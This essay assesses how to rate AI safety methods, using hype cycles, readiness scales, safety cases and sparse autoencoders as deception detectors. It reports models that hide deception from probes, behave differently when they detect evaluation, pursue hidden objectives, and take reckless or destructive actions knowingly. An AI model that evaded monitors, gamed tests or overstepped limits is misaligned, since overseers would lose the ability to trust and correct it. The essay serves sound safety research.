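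### How a rise and fall could happen

Some technologies do follow the curve, and *Hype Cycle Dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) offers a possible explanation. In its model, a peak and a collapse result from the time experts need to find a technology's faults.

In the model, investors watch a pool of expert opinions and become keener to invest as it grows. Every opinion starts out enthusiastic because nobody has discovered the drawbacks yet. The longer an opinion stays in the pool, the more information it reflects and the more likely it is to turn sceptical. Experts repeatedly take out the opinion that has waited longest. If it is still enthusiastic, the expert replaces it with a new enthusiastic opinion, whose waiting time starts from zero. If it has turned sceptical, the expert does not replace it.

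While the pool is small, experts reach each opinion before scepticism has had time to develop. Almost every opinion goes back in and new ones keep arriving, so the pool grows. As it grows, experts take longer to reach each opinion. Eventually scepticism has time to develop, and opinions start to leave the pool faster than new ones arrive.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the pool of opinions as a queue. In the simplest version, every opinion turns sceptical after waiting a fixed time *T*. If *B* experts each read *μ* opinions a week and the pool contains *N* opinions, the wait is roughly *N*/(*Bμ*) weeks, so opinions begin to turn sceptical when *N* passes *BμT*.

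An example with invented numbers shows how much slower the rise can be than the fall. Suppose 10 experts each read 10 opinions per week, opinions turn sceptical after two weeks, and one new opinion arrives each week. The threshold is 10 × 10 × 2, or 200 opinions, which the pool takes almost four years to reach. For about two more weeks, experts are still reading opinions that joined before the threshold, so nothing seems wrong. Then everything they read is sceptical. They remove 100 opinions a week while only one arrives, and the pool is nearly empty about two weeks later.

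The technology never gets worse in this model. Hashemi and colleagues left out technical maturity to isolate the human side of the hype cycle, so a sound technology would suffer the same collapse as a poor one. They also wanted to show that hype cycles can arise even when people decide rationally, so the model doesn't need anyone to behave foolishly. But it assumes the most important part, which is that enthusiasm comes first and opinions sour with time. The model shows one way a collapse could happen, but not how often real collapses happen that way.

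It also gives no reason for a lasting recovery. In the invented example, the pool starts to refill after the collapse and will collapse again when it reaches the threshold, which looks more like a phoenix than a climb to the plateau. *Modeling Hype* (2026), a conference paper, attributes recovery to the technology itself. Media attention inflates expectations, but adoption also funds further development, and it picks up again as the technology's capabilities improve. The simulations are preliminary and have yet to be compared with industry data.

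*Mirage of Maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) argues the opposite, that social dynamics alone can generate the curve, including the recovery. If either mechanism can produce the same shape, the shape alone can't show whether a technology improved. Researchers might regain interest in a deception probe, for example, because its error rate fell or because other researchers were interested. A reader would have to look at the error rate to find out which.

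### Labels that cover too much

Even an accurate placement may be little help in judging a particular method, because many of Gartner's entries are broad. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* reported on the company's 2024 chart for artificial intelligence, which placed generative AI beyond the peak. The entry covered chatbots, image generators and programming assistants, which have different users and fail in different ways. Also in 2024, The Economist cited a survey in which only 5.1 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than a few months earlier. Business use has since grown considerably, so the dip was a poor predictor of later use.

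Linden and Fenn had already noticed that one technology can be at several points on the hype cycle at once. In 2003 they placed speech recognition in the trough for desktop computers but further along, on the slope, for call centres. A single position would have misled at least one group of buyers.

Gartner (2025) offers more than 130 hype cycles, and its main chart for emerging technologies that year had themes as broad as "autonomous business" and "techno-societal fragility". The business categories nearest to AI safety are also broad. "Explainable AI" can include both a bank's explanation of why its software refused a loan and a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model. "AI governance tools" can include software that inventories a company's models, which has nothing to do with detecting deception.

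Suppose an analyst placed explainable AI in the trough because banks had found their loan explanations confusing. That would have no bearing on whether a probe can catch a model lying. An AI company that dropped its probes because of the label would be giving up on a method the banks had never tried. The same confusion can work in a method's favour if governance software reaches the plateau and people assume that deception monitors have too.

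### What a reader can still use

The best-supported part of the hype cycle is also the oldest. In 1992, three years before Gartner's first chart, the writer Howard Fosdick observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to the people who run a company's computers. Gerard reports that Fenn adapted her curve from Fosdick's graph. Fosdick did not measure the pattern, but he did not assume that a technology would recover after the publicity faded. He thought a technology with a future would have early users who could say from experience that it worked for them. A reader can apply the same check to a safety method at its most fashionable by asking who has used it, for what, and with what result.

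The hype cycle gives supporters of a technology in the trough less reason for hope than they tend to think. Gerard objects that blockchain advocates invoke it just when they have no evidence that their technology will recover. He is right that a fall does not predict a later rise, though he exaggerates in treating Gartner's admission that technologies can fail as recent, since Linden and Fenn described extinct technologies in 2003. The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough has about a four in ten chance of coming back. That chance is too low to reassure anyone who relies on an unfashionable safety method, but high enough that being out of fashion is not a good reason to dismiss one. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers greeted with excitement and later with disappointment.

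A hype label is most useful for understanding how people respond to a method. It can help explain why a method attracts money and applicants one year and little of either the next, and it may alert a funder to useful work that others have abandoned for the wrong reasons. It cannot rank methods. Linden and Fenn acknowledged this themselves, calling the hype cycle a useful educational tool and recommending that companies set their priorities with other tools, such as scorecards that compare the options.

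## The case for several ratings, or for a stated claim

Linden and Fenn recommended scorecards that rate an option on several criteria, and many people who have adapted readiness levels to AI have also moved toward using several ratings. They object that a level records little besides how realistic a test was. A company could earn a high level by running a deception probe on live traffic and still have no agreed definition of deception. The level would be correct, but many readers would take it to mean that the probe works.

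Some critics keep NASA's readiness scale but attach conditions to it. Others drop it and ask what a tool could reveal, or whether a given system is safe enough for a given use.

### A ladder with planned steps backward

Companies often adjust an existing machine learning model to their own data and deploy it without testing how it behaves inside a larger product. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines ten levels meant to stop teams from skipping those tests. The table condenses the levels, and its last four rows follow the preprint of the same name (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021).

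| Level | Stage | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | A sound mathematical idea and a research plan |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results in a simulated setting close to the real one |
| 3 | System development | Well-designed, tested prototype code |
| 4 | Proof of concept | A demonstration on real data from a practical use |
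| 5 | Capability | A working module of a larger application |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code, checked on adversarial and unfamiliar data |
| 7 | Integration | Tests of critical scenarios with existing production systems |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Trials alongside the live service, then a decision on deployment |
| 9 | Deployment | Continuous monitoring for changes in data and performance |

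To leave a level, a team must pass a review, in which the reviewers either let the technology move up or list the remaining work. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Most reviewers are colleagues, so they offer less protection against optimism than GAO's outside experts. However, Lavin and colleagues attach a risk score to each requirement, while GAO keeps risk out of its assessments. The score is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value, rated from 1 to 10.

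They also provide for technologies moving back to lower levels. Some of these returns are planned, such as from level 4 to level 2 when a proof of concept needs more research, and from level 9 to level 4 for a deployed system. Others happen when a team discovers a problem, such as a vision algorithm that needs a better camera than the product will have. Reviewers may also send a component back because funding or priorities have changed. The preprint requires any change to a deployed component to go back to level 7 or earlier. On a NASA project that uses hundreds of cameras to spot meteors, the team returned a promising training technique from level 8 to level 7 so that it would not delay everything else.

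Each technology has a "TRL card", a running record of its owners, data, versions, assumptions and known weak spots. One card gives level 4 to software that helps experts inspect images of brain tissue. It also records an accuracy above 97 percent on the five main types of brain cancer, and an assumption that the images used in practice come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. A hospital with a different scanner would learn more from that assumption than from the level.

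Lavin and colleagues describe their framework modestly, as a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot. They support it with projects that used it, but offer no comparison with similar teams that worked without it.

### How much the claim covers

A probe can be ready to catch one kind of lie in one chatbot but far from ready to catch deception in general. *AI Watch*, a 2022 report for the European Commission by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, addresses this problem by giving each technology a curve on its own chart instead of a single level. The horizontal axis shows generality, the range of tasks and settings the technology has to handle, and the vertical axis shows the readiness level. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021) introduced these charts.

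Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated technologies such as machine translation, facial recognition and self-driving cars from published work, and a panel of specialists checked the ratings. Only the narrow versions reached high levels. That result predates ChatGPT, and general systems have improved a lot since, but the argument for the second axis still holds because a level has no definite meaning without a stated scope. A flat curve suggests that developers can broaden the technology without losing much readiness, while a steep drop shows where broadening it becomes hard.

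For a deception probe, the horizontal axis might run from false statements about a company's products, through lies on any subject, to any attempt by a model to mislead the people overseeing it. A developer who reported a level only for false statements about products could be accurate and still mislead readers, who would see the word "deception" and assume the level applied to the whole range.

### Five gates

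In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) write about military AI, such as software that recognizes targets or plans routes. They object that a system can reach readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose that every system pass five gates before full deployment.

| Gate | What evaluators look for | Main difficulty |
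|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system keeps to commanders' intent, the law and ethical limits, even in new situations | Deciding how much is enough is partly a value judgement |
| Justified confidence | Tests in varied and hostile conditions give good reason to trust it | It may take thousands of test cases, and unknown failures remain |
| Governance | Named people monitor it, record changes and can shut it down | Formal processes can become box-ticking |
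| Data readiness | Training and test data cover the conditions it will meet | Combat data are scarce, and simulations may be unrealistic |
| Human readiness | Operators know its limits and when to overrule it | Assessments can be subjective |

Justified confidence comes closest to what a safety team means by "usable", because it ties the evidence to a decision. Browne and Bailey ask whether a 5 percent error rate is tolerable in a particular mission, and the answer may differ between a system that controls a weapon and one that only makes recommendations. They would allow an urgent deployment of a system that has only partly passed a gate if the commanders know about the shortfall, but a low score on alignment or confidence should normally stop it.

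Gates like these can change a system's rating drastically. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, report that in case studies with an earlier version of the framework, some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 once assessors considered AI-specific risks. The gap does not prove that the lower scores were right. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that assessors could apply the gates with existing tools, but they do not test the gates on a real system.

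### A minimum with caps

Vasquez and colleagues turned the idea of several ratings into an explicit formula. They merged Lavin's levels, the first edition of the European Commission report and six dimensions from *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations* (Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer, 2019). A person or a language model can apply the resulting nine-level scale to a written description of a project.

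The rating begins with the most realistic setting in which the technology has been shown to work. The levels broadly follow NASA's test environments. A shadow deployment, in which the system runs on live data without affecting the service, counts as level 7.

Each of the six dimensions can then cap the rating. They cover the specification of the task, the existence of the necessary data, the quality of the data, the legality of using them, the expert knowledge available and the choice of learning method. A dimension with no stated problem has a cap of 9, which has no effect. A stated problem brings the cap down to 6 or 4, depending on how serious it is. The final rule is

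*ℓ*\* = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅, *c*₆, *ρ*)

where *ℓ* is the level from the evidence and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the caps. The last term, *ρ*, is 7 for a product in a regulated field without stated certification, and 9 otherwise.

Vasquez and colleagues have not rated a deception probe, so the example here applies their published rules to an invented one. A company runs its probe in shadow mode on live traffic, which gives *ℓ* = 7. Its description admits that the staff who label the training examples do not agree on what counts as deception. Vasquez and colleagues name an undefined learning target as an example of a gap, so the specification cap *c*₁ falls below 9, but they do not state whether it falls to 6 or to 4. If the description admits no other problem and the field is unregulated, the probe scores either

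min(7, 6, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 6, or min(7, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 4.

More live testing would not raise either score, whereas an agreed definition would restore the 7.

Leaving the disagreement out of the company's description would have the same effect, because *c*₁ would stay at 9 and the probe would score 7. Vasquez and colleagues treat silence as neutral because their classifier uses only the written description. That is reasonable for software, but it rewards a company for hiding a problem. A human reviewer could ask for the definition.

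### How Vasquez and colleagues tested it

The RAIL software splits the work among several copies of a language model, because a single copy tended to invent gaps the text didn't mention and to discount stated ones when the results were strong. One copy rates the evidence, and six others each check one dimension without seeing the rest. Any of these six that imposes a cap must quote the passage that justifies it. Ordinary code then calculates the minimum, and a final copy of the model can lower the result but not raise it.

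The test used ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision from one Mexican institution. The same open model, Qwen3 32B, rated them in four ways.

| Scale | Method | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | One model, one pass | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| European Commission's AI version | One model, one pass | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified scale with caps | One model, one pass | 4.7 | 3–5 |
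| Unified scale with caps | RAIL's panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

With the European Commission's version, the model put six of the ten theses at level 7. One received that rating because an algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, although the model's output included the caveat that one object left the algorithm's wider use uncertain. On the unified scale, the panel gave eight theses the same level as the single model did and lowered the other two from 5 to 4. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes, the copy responsible for data quality found that the thesis described its validation data as unbalanced, which the single model had missed.

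Student theses are rarely one step from deployment, so the 7s look too high. But no experts had rated the theses, so nobody can say whether 4 was more accurate than 5 for the tomato detector. The test gives some evidence that dividing the task helps a model identify a flaw acknowledged in the text, but very little evidence that the resulting levels are right.

### Rating a check instead of a product

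These scales rate AI products, such as translators, drones and tomato detectors. A deception probe is a check on another AI system, and its failures are harder to see. A bad translation reads badly, and a farmer can find the tomatoes that a detector missed, but a probe raises no alert when it misses a lie. A month without alerts on live traffic may mean that the model was honest or that the probe missed its lies. Successful operation, the highest level on every scale, is therefore weaker evidence for a check than for a product. To estimate how much a probe misses, testers have to plant lies they know about, and these may differ from the lies a model would tell on its own.

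Specification, which is close to paperwork for many products, also becomes a research problem for the probe. People can agree fairly easily on what a tomato is, but to label an answer as deceptive, they may have to decide what the model had represented as true and whether it was trying to mislead anyone.

Browne and Bailey's alignment gate becomes circular here. If a developer cites a clean report from a probe as evidence that a model is aligned, they can't show that the probe is reliable by assuming that the model is aligned and so not trying to evade it. The evidence for the probe has to hold up even if the model is working against it. Browne and Bailey did not design their gates for that situation, since they limited them to narrow systems under human supervision.

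### Ordering tools by what they could reveal

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger lists eight levels of interpretability, roughly in order of difficulty, and does not use demonstration stages. A tech tree shows which technologies depend on which others.

Hubinger separates "best-case" work, in which researchers choose a part of a model and explain it, from "worst-case" work, in which they establish whether something exists anywhere in the model. He also asks whether a tool would stay reliable when developers train a model against its results. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about coins, but if it is weaker, the model may still care about them in a form that the tool no longer detects.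 Hubinger uses "deceptive model" to mean one that understands its training well enough to play along.

| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important individual parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Explain how those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Train against a tool's findings about parts without spoiling the tool |
| 4 | Find out whether a property exists anywhere in a non-deceptive model |
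| 5 | Explain how such a property developed in a non-deceptive model |
| 6 | Reliably train such a property in or out of a non-deceptive model |
| 7 | Detect deception as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it |
| 8 | Train that deception away |

By these definitions, a sparse autoencoder that explains some of a model's features is a level 1 tool, although Hubinger did not classify the method. Even if engineers scaled it up, ran it on live traffic and took it to TRL 7, it would still be at level 1 of the tree, because a good explanation of some parts of a model cannot rule out deception in the others.

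In the tree, a level 4 tool works only on models that are not trying to evade it, and developers with no better tool cannot check whether their model is trying to. Hubinger proposes using level 6 tools to rule out a property that deception is thought to require, perhaps long-range planning, so that deception never develops. The plan fails if a model can become deceptive without that property.

Hubinger expected some of the order to be wrong, and he thought researchers would solve parts of different levels at different times. His levels also have no pass mark. A reader can learn from the tree what a tool is for, but needs test results to find out whether it works.

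### Arguing for one system and one use

People who write a safety case start with a system and a use, and use methods only as evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

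A common format links claims to evidence through arguments. For example, a company might claim that one version of its model is safe enough to answer customers' questions about bills. It might support this with a second claim, that a probe flags at least 90 percent of false statements about charges, and cite a test with planted falsehoods as evidence. The company then has to argue that the planted falsehoods resemble real ones and that it can tolerate missing up to 10 percent. The probe needs no maturity grade, because it only has to support this claim. A company that wanted to use the same probe in a medical chatbot would need a new argument.

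The format does not guarantee a good argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue goals it hides from its developers. The reviewers found that the case referred to "Model X" and "Deployment Y", while the evidence came from particular model versions in a loosely defined internal setting. Terms such as "severe harm" had no precise definition, some evidence came with no explanation of why it supported the claim, and several objections remained unanswered. These faults are serious, but the reviewers could trace each one to a particular step in the argument, which they could not have done with a bare "TRL 5" rating.

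Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue, at release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. They want developers to start the safety case early and maintain it until they retire the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the traditional method relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, and modern AI has neither. The same problem affects every scale that treats past tests as a guide to future behaviour.

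### What the extra detail costs

Adding dimensions gives raters more to disagree about, especially when a dimension is as vague as alignment. They have less room to disagree about dimensions they can look up. For example, *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* (2026), a review of AI that grades surgeons' skills, reports six items alongside the TRL, including whether a system works in real time and whether researchers have validated it on other datasets or at other sites. A single level also requires judgement, as NASA concedes. For *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026), two reviewers rated each study separately and chose the lower level when the reporting did not settle the matter. They also warned readers that the level was independent of scientific quality.

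The number of scales is itself a problem. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) offers nine levels and a separate score for language model prompts alone. Vasquez and colleagues cite two earlier schemes called the "AI readiness level", one for national security and one for Italian firms, and give their own scale almost the same name. A reader who sees "AIRL 4" has to find out which of the three scales it refers to.

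Reporting only the lowest rating can also hide which part is weak. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues rated 25 ideas for AI products with a tool that displays every dimension. The idea closest to market scored one level lower on AI readiness than on technology readiness because it lacked a defined learning target. The team saw the problem and fixed it before building the product. The example is useful, but the trial doesn't show that the tool improves results, because it had no control group and none of the 25 ideas had fully reached the market.

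Taking a minimum makes sense only if the things compared share a scale. A system can be rated by its lowest part because every part has a TRL. RAIL compares things like a test environment and a legal problem, so somebody had to decide that unresolved legality is as limiting as having only laboratory evidence. The caps of 4 and 6 are conventions, and different conventions would produce different levels.

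Busy readers will still ask for one number, and a report can give them one if it includes the reason. "Level 4, because the labellers do not agree on what deception is; level 7 otherwise" takes a few seconds to read, and a funder can use it to decide what to pay for next, which a bare 4 does not allow. A manager deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the probe is good enough for that release. No level can answer that, even if it is the minimum of ratings on many dimensions. The manager can at least accept or reject a claim that names the model, the use and the error rate.

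## Does enthusiasm track evidence? Interpretability on both scales

Sparse autoencoders are a good case for comparing what people expected of a safety method with what they had shown it could do, because the history is short and well documented. Researchers became excited about them in 2024 and disappointed in 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic was using them to examine models before release.

### What Anthropic showed in 2024

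In 2024, Anthropic tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, as they had on small ones. According to *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders*, Feedbagel's summary of Anthropic's paper, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, and others related to deception, power-seeking or flattery. The researchers could also steer the model towards an idea by changing its activations while it wrote. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

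This was good evidence that the method finds features people can name in a full-size model, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a deceptive model. A feature that activates on passages about deception may respond as strongly to a detective novel as to the model's own lie. The evidence also didn't show that sparse autoencoders were better than tools that need less compute, because nobody yet had a large benchmark for comparing them.

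### Comparisons with simpler tools

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is such a benchmark. It uses 500 concepts for each of four places inside two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sets two tasks. In the detection task, a method must tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering task, a language model judges whether the steered answer is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and falls sharply if any of the three is poor.

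| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with its existing feature labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with the feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

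Much of the autoencoder's poor detection score came from bad feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words does at least as well, and anyone with labelled examples can train a probe with less compute. Better feature selection did not improve steering. The probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the autoencoder at steering, so a single grade covering both tasks would be misleading for either tool.

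Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to safety work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. Some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and others were harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

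The team expected a detector built on a few features to do well on the unfamiliar data. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental differences between two datasets, whereas a detector limited to a handful of meaningful features should be less likely to rely on such differences. But an ordinary linear probe did better, scoring 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A detector using a single feature could not fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and handled similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

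In a follow-up test that helps locate the fault, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was up to 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder was discarding some of the information the probe needed. They could not tell how much of the remaining problem came from poorly learned features and how much from the idea of "harmful intent", which may not reduce to a few simple concepts.

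The autoencoder did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected such flaws before training its detectors, so the probe benefited too, and the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's contribution.

After these results, the team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders. It kept them as a tool, but doubted that they would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had put too much into them. It based this partly on work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no reliable advantage for probes built on autoencoder features over ordinary probes, and showed that simpler methods could find flaws in datasets nearly as well. In *Takeaways from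 our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished once they found a strong simple method to compare with. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation. This study and DeepMind's are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, worked at Stanford.

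In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the features people name are the ones that are really there. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart, but the result shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features it is supposed to find.

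### A partial reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench treated the autoencoders unfairly because of its labels, which a language model had written from examples of each feature. They instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag that was usually present when the feature was active and usually absent when it was not. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the best matches, up to 50 per site.

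On several sites, the autoencoders now steered about as well as LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute and had scored 0.615 in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA also favors the autoencoders, because LoRA's score was measured with AxBench's original labels. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen used their simpler labels, and LoRA might have improved too.

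Their result matters more for naming features than for steering. If turning up a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes something the feature does, not just a coincidence in the examples. On that measure alone, the autoencoders came close to prompting. But choosing the best 50 matches shows only that some features have reliable names, and an autoencoder may still lack the feature a safety team needs. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more suitable for research than for a product.

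### Two forecasts for the whole field

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) summarizes Amodei's hope as an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, also reports that Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

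The AI Frontiers commentary, published in May, argues that the field should expect much less from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by finding the parts responsible. A large model takes up terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The commentary also lists earlier disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. A DeepMind team spent months studying one ability of its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the explanation it found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

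These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone will soon explain a whole model. They are weaker reasons to doubt a tool with one narrow task, such as detecting whether a user intends harm, which DeepMind's probe did well without explaining anything else. The commentary favors methods that look at broad patterns of activity, which its author helped to develop. It overstates its case when it describes the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent, because researchers had already used interpretability to investigate a model with a concealed goal.

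In that exercise, also from 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, with sparse autoencoders among their tools. Smith and colleagues still had hopes for exploratory debugging, and they cite this work as an example of it. The exercise was closer to a real investigation than either AxBench task because the teams did not know in advance which concept to look for, and training a probe requires choosing a concept first. But the successful teams could also search the training data, while the team that failed had access to neither the data nor the model's internals, so the results don't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

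### What laboratories use interpretability for now

Anthropic added interpretability to its published safety assessments in September 2025. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that the report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits of the model's internals. One problem the report addressed is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would pass the assessment and could still misbehave afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested to see whether its behavior changed in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, which they could not have learned just by reading its answers.

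DeepMind's team was moving in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), it announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and was instead trying to solve particular safety problems and measure progress on them. The paper's motivating example was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5.

In 2026, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder in an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, training it on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The investigators also estimated which features influenced the model's behavior, so they did not rely on the names alone.

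Anthropic has since added tools that produce sentences. Its *Natural language autoencoders* presents a pair of networks, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. A good score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true.

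One result does suggest that the descriptions pick up something real. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that they indicated the model recognized an evaluation on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. We would expect a difference in this direction from a working tool, since only the benchmark problems were tests. The figures don't measure how often the model recognized an evaluation and the tool missed it.

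Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. This affects what the developer should do next, because explaining a rule can help when a model doesn't know it but is unlikely to help when the model knows the rule and breaks it.

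The November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 measured evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

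*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures are hard to use because Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. The first would make the assessment too optimistic, and the second too pessimistic. Rerunning the same audits with the awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did in some scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, would help distinguish the two cases.

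Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved much of its effort from trying to understand models completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems.

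Much of this work uses newer tools than sparse autoencoders. In *Circuits Updates*, for instance, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is using at its intermediate layers. Anthropic still works on autoencoders. It presents a new variant in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) and asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Success with natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens is not evidence that the enthusiasts of 2024 were right about sparse autoencoders.

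### The same history on both scales

The table places sparse autoencoders on both scales at three dates. Neither NASA nor Gartner has rated them, so the levels come from comparing the published results with NASA's software descriptions, and the phases from comparing the public mood with Gartner's descriptions. The table gives separate levels for two claims, that the method finds features people can name and that it detects deception.

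| Date | Hype cycle phase | TRL for "finds nameable features" | TRL for "detects deception" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Near the peak | 4 | 2 |
| Spring 2025 | Falling into the trough | 4 | 3 at most |
| Late 2026 | In the trough, or just leaving it | 6, possibly 7 | 3 at most |

In mid-2024, Anthropic had a complete process for finding and labelling features, and it worked on a full-size model in the laboratory, which fits level 4. Detecting deception was only a proposed use, which fits level 2. The mood changed a great deal over the following year, but the process stayed at level 4. The negative results had not undone the earlier demonstration, since people could still name the features.

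The readiness level for detecting deception may have risen as enthusiasm fell. By March 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had tried using autoencoder features as deception detectors. Smith and colleagues report that ordinary linear probes did better. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to use autoencoders, but readiness levels don't measure whether a simpler tool works better. Level 3 requires only a laboratory experiment on the central function, and this test was one.

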